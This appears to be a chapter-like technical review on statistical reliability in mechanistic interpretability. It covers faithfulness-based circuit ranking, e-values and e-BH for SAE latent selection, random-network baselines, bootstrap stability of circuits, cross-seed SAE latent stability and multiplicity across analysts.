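### Faithfulness scores that rank circuits wrongly

Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness picks the better circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, scored each circuit on 100 prompts, and then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For the year task, they counted correct answers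 instead. They considered a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

They ran four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained models. With resampled ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Following the score in those cases lost an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. On 100 prompts, one point is one changed answer, so some of these misrankings are probably noise.

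The ablation method made a much larger difference. When Geng and colleagues generated candidates by randomly editing the known circuit for the year task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampled ablation and 53.4% with zero-ablation. With zero-ablation, the wrongly preferred candidate did 25.5 points worse on average, far too large a gap to be noise. Mean-ablation misranked 6.2% of pairs on this task, close to resampling, but 24.7% on the indirect object task, where resampling misranked 6.1%.

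Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, so a circuit can score well because it handles artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals in both circuits. In 96 cases, restoring some set of signals reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts, and in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

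This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 random sets per pair, and it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Their standard of quality also relies on resampled ablation, so it may share some of the distortion. It is sensible to score candidate circuits with more than one kind of ablation and to be wary of a ranking that changes between them.

### Stopping early

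Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers like to watch the results and stop once the evidence looks strong. Stopping this way makes ordinary p-values invalid. If an intervention has no effect, a researcher who tests at the 5% level after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

E-values avoid this by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose a researcher ablates a latent and a matched control on each prompt and records which ablation lowers the score more. The researcher starts with one unit of money and, before each prompt, bets half of the current total on the latent. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the latent matters no more than the control, it should win half of the time, so the researcher gains nothing on average.

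The researcher's current wealth is the e-value. Asiaee (2026) gives the general formula, for a score $B_t$ between 0 and 1 on prompt $t$, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*:

$$K_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big),\qquad P\big(K_n\ge 1/\delta\ \text{for some }n\big)\le\delta$$

Here $m$ is the average score if the null hypothesis is true, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the researcher must choose before seeing the result for prompt $t$. In the example, $B_t$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $m$ is one half and $\lambda_t$ is 1. The inequality on the right is Ville's inequality. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise the game would be profitable on average.

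A researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the e-value reaches 20, however many prompts have been tested. In the example, eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8\approx25.6$. If the latent wins on 80% of prompts, the e-value typically reaches 20 after about 16 prompts.

The bets must be fair given everything the researcher has already seen. Correlated prompts, such as those from the same template, can make them unfair, so the researcher should place only one bet per template.

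### E-values for a whole dictionary

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a counterpart for e-values, called e-BH. The researcher sorts the $m$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $m/(kq)$, and reports the first $k$ latents, where $q$ is the target FDR. With 10,000 latents and a target of 10%, reporting 50 latents requires each of them to have an e-value of at least

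$$\frac{10{,}000}{50\times0.1}=2{,}000$$

Wealth grows exponentially, so a latent that wins on 80% of prompts typically needs only about 41 prompts to reach 2,000.

The method controls the FDR at $q$ however the latents depend on each other. Each false finding on a list of $k$ latents makes up a share $1/k$ of the list, and the cut-off ensures that this share is at most $q/m$ times the latent's e-value. Since the average e-value of an irrelevant latent is at most 1, each one contributes at most $q/m$ to the FDR, and together they contribute at most $q$. For the same guarantee with 10,000 latents, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would need its target FDR divided by about 9.8.

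In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (ICML 2026 workshop), Khera applied e-BH to ablations of SAE latents in GPT-2. Each latent's e-value measured the evidence from paired ablations that the latent was necessary for the indirect object task. With a 5% false discovery rate target, the method selected six of 89 candidates, each of which must have had an e-value of at least $89/(6\times0.05)\approx297$. Five of the six had published descriptions that fitted the task. On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

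Khera also tried knockoffs with normally distributed fakes on the same data, and this method selected no latents. The comparison is weak if it used the knockoff+ rule, which at a 5% target reports either at least 20 latents or none. The 5% guarantee covers only the testing of the 89 candidates. If the researcher chose those candidates using the same prompts, the e-values would be too large.

### Certifying the size of an effect

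E-values can also give a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The researcher runs a separate bet against every possible value of the average effect and discards a value once the wealth from its bet reaches 20. With 95% probability, the remaining values always include the true average.

Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The starting point was a corrupted prompt on which the model did badly, and the intervention copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a run on the original prompt. The recovery score was the share of the gap that this closed:

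$$\frac{\text{patched score}-\text{corrupted score}}{\text{original score}-\text{corrupted score}}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The 13-head circuit had an average recovery of 0.972. Betting certified that the true average was at least 0.90 after 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method that uses only the range of the scores. Certifying 0.95 took 357 prompts with betting, while the simpler method had not managed it after 2,000.

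A certified score does not show that a circuit is complete. A circuit of only three heads had an average recovery of 0.964, almost the same as that of the circuit with 13 heads. Limiting each recovery value to between 0 and 1 can also hide damage. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the other half, the average recovery without the limits is 0, but the score would be 0.5.

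The certificate also holds only for the kind of intervention the researcher specified. Asiaee made smaller versions of an image classifier and swapped some of their internal values with those from other images. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement by betting. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, too low for a 90% certificate.

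The method lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as each result is weighted to undo the uneven sampling. An intervention sampled twice as often as planned gets half the weight. In Asiaee's experiments, this did not save compute. Showing that agreement was below 70% took a median of 118 tests when sampling was adapted to earlier failures and 88 with ordinary sampling. Certifying a version with about 92% agreement at the 90% level took 3,800 tests with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with ordinary sampling.

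Scanning many components and reporting the best one still requires a correction. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction as one option. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 5% error rate would then require an e-value of 2,880 instead of 20. Asiaee names FDR control with e-values, which Khera used, as the next step.

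## Whether findings survive random networks, new samples and other analysts

A finding about a latent can mislead even if the latent passes a held-out test and a controlled ablation, because neither test shows whether an untrained network would give the same result, whether the latent would appear in another SAE, or whether a researcher using different settings would have found it.

### Dead salmon and random networks

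In 2009, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested a great many spots in the brain without correcting for their number, found some whose signal predicted the emotional situations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper cites earlier studies showing that saliency maps can still look sensible after a network's weights are randomised, and that probes can recover information from randomised activations with surprisingly high accuracy. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible explanations,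 even when the weights were random. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to a high-level algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network.

In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT (an early Google language model) with random weights, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive. A probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

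Correcting for multiple tests removes the salmon result, but it would not remove the probe result, because the relation between activations and sentiment is real. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so a sentence's average activation depends on its words, and words such as "awful" predict a negative review. Testing more sentences would make the p-value smaller.

The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to change the null hypothesis. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with random weights and compares the result on the trained network, $T_{\text{obs}}$, with the results on the copies, $T_1,\dots,T_B$:

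$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\;T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The test used 20 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them.

With 20 copies, a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that training added nothing, and the gap between the trained and random networks widened in later layers. Correcting for testing 12 layers would take at least 239 copies.

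### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues regard random baselines as a low bar and propose treating every explanation as an estimated quantity. The researcher specifies a set of questions $q$ about the network, such as how the score changes when a certain latent is ablated, a class of possible explanations, such as circuits, and a measure of error $D$. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the smallest average error

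$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to }q,\;e\text{'s answer to }q\big)\big]$$

A search on a limited number of prompts only estimates this explanation, so the researcher should report how uncertain the estimate is, for example by listing several circuits that fit the data about equally well.

More data will not help if several explanations tie for the smallest error. In the redundant pair, either latent A or latent B is enough to give the full score of 1. A alone, B alone and the two together therefore all reproduce the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Ablating only A in the full network rules out the circuit with only A, which predicts a score of 0 when the true score is 1.

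### What a random network computes

Finding structure in a random network is not necessarily an error. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what activated each of 100 latents per SAE, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. Scores for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but random networks scored lower at the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which destroyed the information in the text, and the scores fell close to chance.

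Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a basic computation. Text is sparse, meaning that any one passage involves few of the possible concepts, and a random network may preserve or even amplify that structure. An SAE trained on such a network could then be describing that structure correctly.

The reply is sound but limited. A latent that fires on a single word in a random network does respond to that word, but it would be a mistake to credit training for the response. The right baseline depends on the claim. Chance is a fair baseline for the claim that activations carry information about sentiment, but showing that a network learned to represent sentiment requires a comparison with random networks. For the claim that a latent drives a behaviour, matched control latents are a better baseline than random networks, which predict so poorly that there is usually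 no behaviour to explain.

Some measures do distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained networks fired on a wider variety of tokens, while latents in random networks mostly kept firing on one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs across seeds on a trained GPT-2 and a random one. In the trained network, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. That share fell sharply in the random network, even though descriptions of its latents could still score well.

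Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead and left the language model intact. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for description quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by intervention.

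Under the 0.8 limit, a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, and in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to it. The third baseline is therefore partly trained. Even so, the results show that high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features.

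A p-value for a latent with a random direction can be perfectly valid, because it concerns only how that latent varies with the behaviour.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the prompts do. They first patched each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

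Averaging over 100 independent prompts makes such variation ten times smaller. But the search keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so small changes in the averages can still move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

To measure this, they used the bootstrap, drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and rerunning the whole search. They did this 100 times for each combination of three models and three tasks. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

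| Source of new prompts | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the task's generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Circuits from new prompts agreed much better than bootstrap circuits did, which is surprising because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample. The bootstrap figure may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a replication. The paraphrase row also leaves out subject-verb agreement.

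Many of these circuits matched the model's behaviour poorly. On the indirect object task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, they had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Swapping one connection in a circuit of three lowers the Jaccard index to 0.5. Instability in such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

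For the task of choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the same model, and six gave circuits with almost the same error, 19–20%. One of these six was the most typical circuit, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

They suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and describe this threshold as tentative. They also distinguish instability from the lack of a unique answer. More prompts or better estimates can reduce only the instability.

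### Latents from other seeds

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their latents. Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% and remained there even after 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE matters more. In SAEs with a sparsity penalty, 0.3% of latents almost never reappeared, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. The SAEs with a sparsity penalty had worse reconstructions, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

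Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents would stay the same with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million.

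Training several SAEs to check each latent takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a latent's stability can mostly be predicted from a single SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a close match in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had none. A classifier predicted stability from six statistics of one SAE, including how often a latent fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. Its AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

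The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between its direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE (AUC 0.816). Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched latents also tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This is evidence against the worry that crowded latents seem stable only because they have more chances to match something nearby.

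The classifier worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on that model's own labels, scoring 0.846 against 0.852. On GPT-2, it scored 0.414, worse than chance, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit the new model, which raised the score to 0.772. These scores somewhat overstate its performance, because the evaluation excluded latents that matched in only one of the two other SAEs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The share of stable latents can also depend heavily on the SAE's settings. It fell from 64% to 3% when the number of active latents per token rose from 64 to 256.

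### When a stability filter discards good latents

Stability seems a natural filter for deciding which latents to study. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested it on a model that predicts protein structures. They showed a language model four stretches of protein on which a latent fired and one on which it did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 latents, 17 (12%) passed this test. Of the 17 latents that were stable across three seeds, nine (53%) passed.

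But the stability cut-off of 0.5 also discarded five of the most interesting latents, which had values between 0.21 and 0.41. Four fired at sites where proteins bind zinc, and one fired on a particular histidine (an amino acid) in a motif of kinases, a type of enzyme. Protein annotations supported all five interpretations. The zinc latents were 6 to 13 times more concentrated at known zinc sites than expected from the amino acids they respond to.

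A simpler filter that used only one SAE did better. It kept latents that had the same amino acid in at least half of the places where they fired. This selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17 that passed the test. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this filter after seeing that it tracked the test results on these same latents, so it needs confirmation on new ones. The language model also seemed to judge mainly by amino acid, which favours such a filter.

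The low stability of the five latents may be partly due to the SAE, which kept 256 of its 2,048 latents active at a time. A latent that doesn't reappear can still describe something real, and discarding it loses a finding without making the others more valid. The annotations show only an association with biology, because the researchers did not intervene on the latents.

### What another analyst would report

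Researchers also make many choices that resampling the data does not vary. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied interpretation methods on tabular data, including 14 ways of scoring feature importance. The interpretations often changed when the researchers split the data differently, and changed more than the predictions did. More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that its ranking of features is reliable.

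Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account of a model, which technical documentation under the EU's AI Act might require them to provide. Mahale tested this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The analyst's choices included the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of performance, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven search methods crashed on every run. Of the 15,840 remaining combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

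A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of where it was in the network and how spread out it was, such as "early layers, distributed". Two analysts chosen at random from the 7,561 would have disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next (28%) placed it in late layers.

| Pairs of analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
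|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, same circuit size | 42.3% |

Circuit size explains most of the disagreement. A third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. About 87% of the "early layers, distributed" statements came from circuits with at least 5,000 connections. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is about what guessing between two names would give. Much of the 73.2% therefore reflects comparisons between large circuits and tiny ones that barely work. The remaining 27% is still too much for an audit. Mahale proposes that at least 80% of defensible analyses should support a statement before anyone files it.

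As with the choice of groups, the analyst can fix these settings in advance or report the result for all of them.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two extracted circuits can also differ when the network uses a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a word from an earlier occurrence of a random sequence, varying only how common the words were in the training data. From each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixture of all the bands, 75 circuits in total.

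Circuits from different bands had average Jaccard indices of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. But repeating the search on fresh prompts from the same band gave indices of 0.39 to 0.80, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search itself.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections found in every band and added those found in only one. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect real differences, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

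The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the circuits for rarer words being larger. It did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
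| What varied | The analyst's choices | The frequency of the words in the prompts |
| Average overlap of circuits | 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.76 between bands |
| Accuracy of circuits | 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the model's own, except in the smallest model |
| Test of function | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right | Whether connections from one circuit help on another's prompts |

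Mahale argues that GPT-2's circuits do not share a mechanism, because their agreement on which prompts they got right was barely above chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This argument is convincing for circuits that perform poorly but weaker for accurate ones, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts will agree on about 90% by chance. A kappa near zero then means only that their rare errors fall on different prompts, which could happen if the circuits shared a core but lacked different minor connections.

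The two results are therefore compatible. Makou and colleagues show that a difference in structure is not enough to infer a difference in mechanism, at least when a single method produces working circuits. Mahale shows that analysts using different methods may report contradictory locations for the same behaviour. Testing whether Mahale's accurate circuits share a core would show whether they differ in mechanism or only in its edges.

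Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, much as stability selection does for features. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Both studies defined circuits by connections between attention heads and MLPs, so neither measured how much circuits of SAE latents vary.
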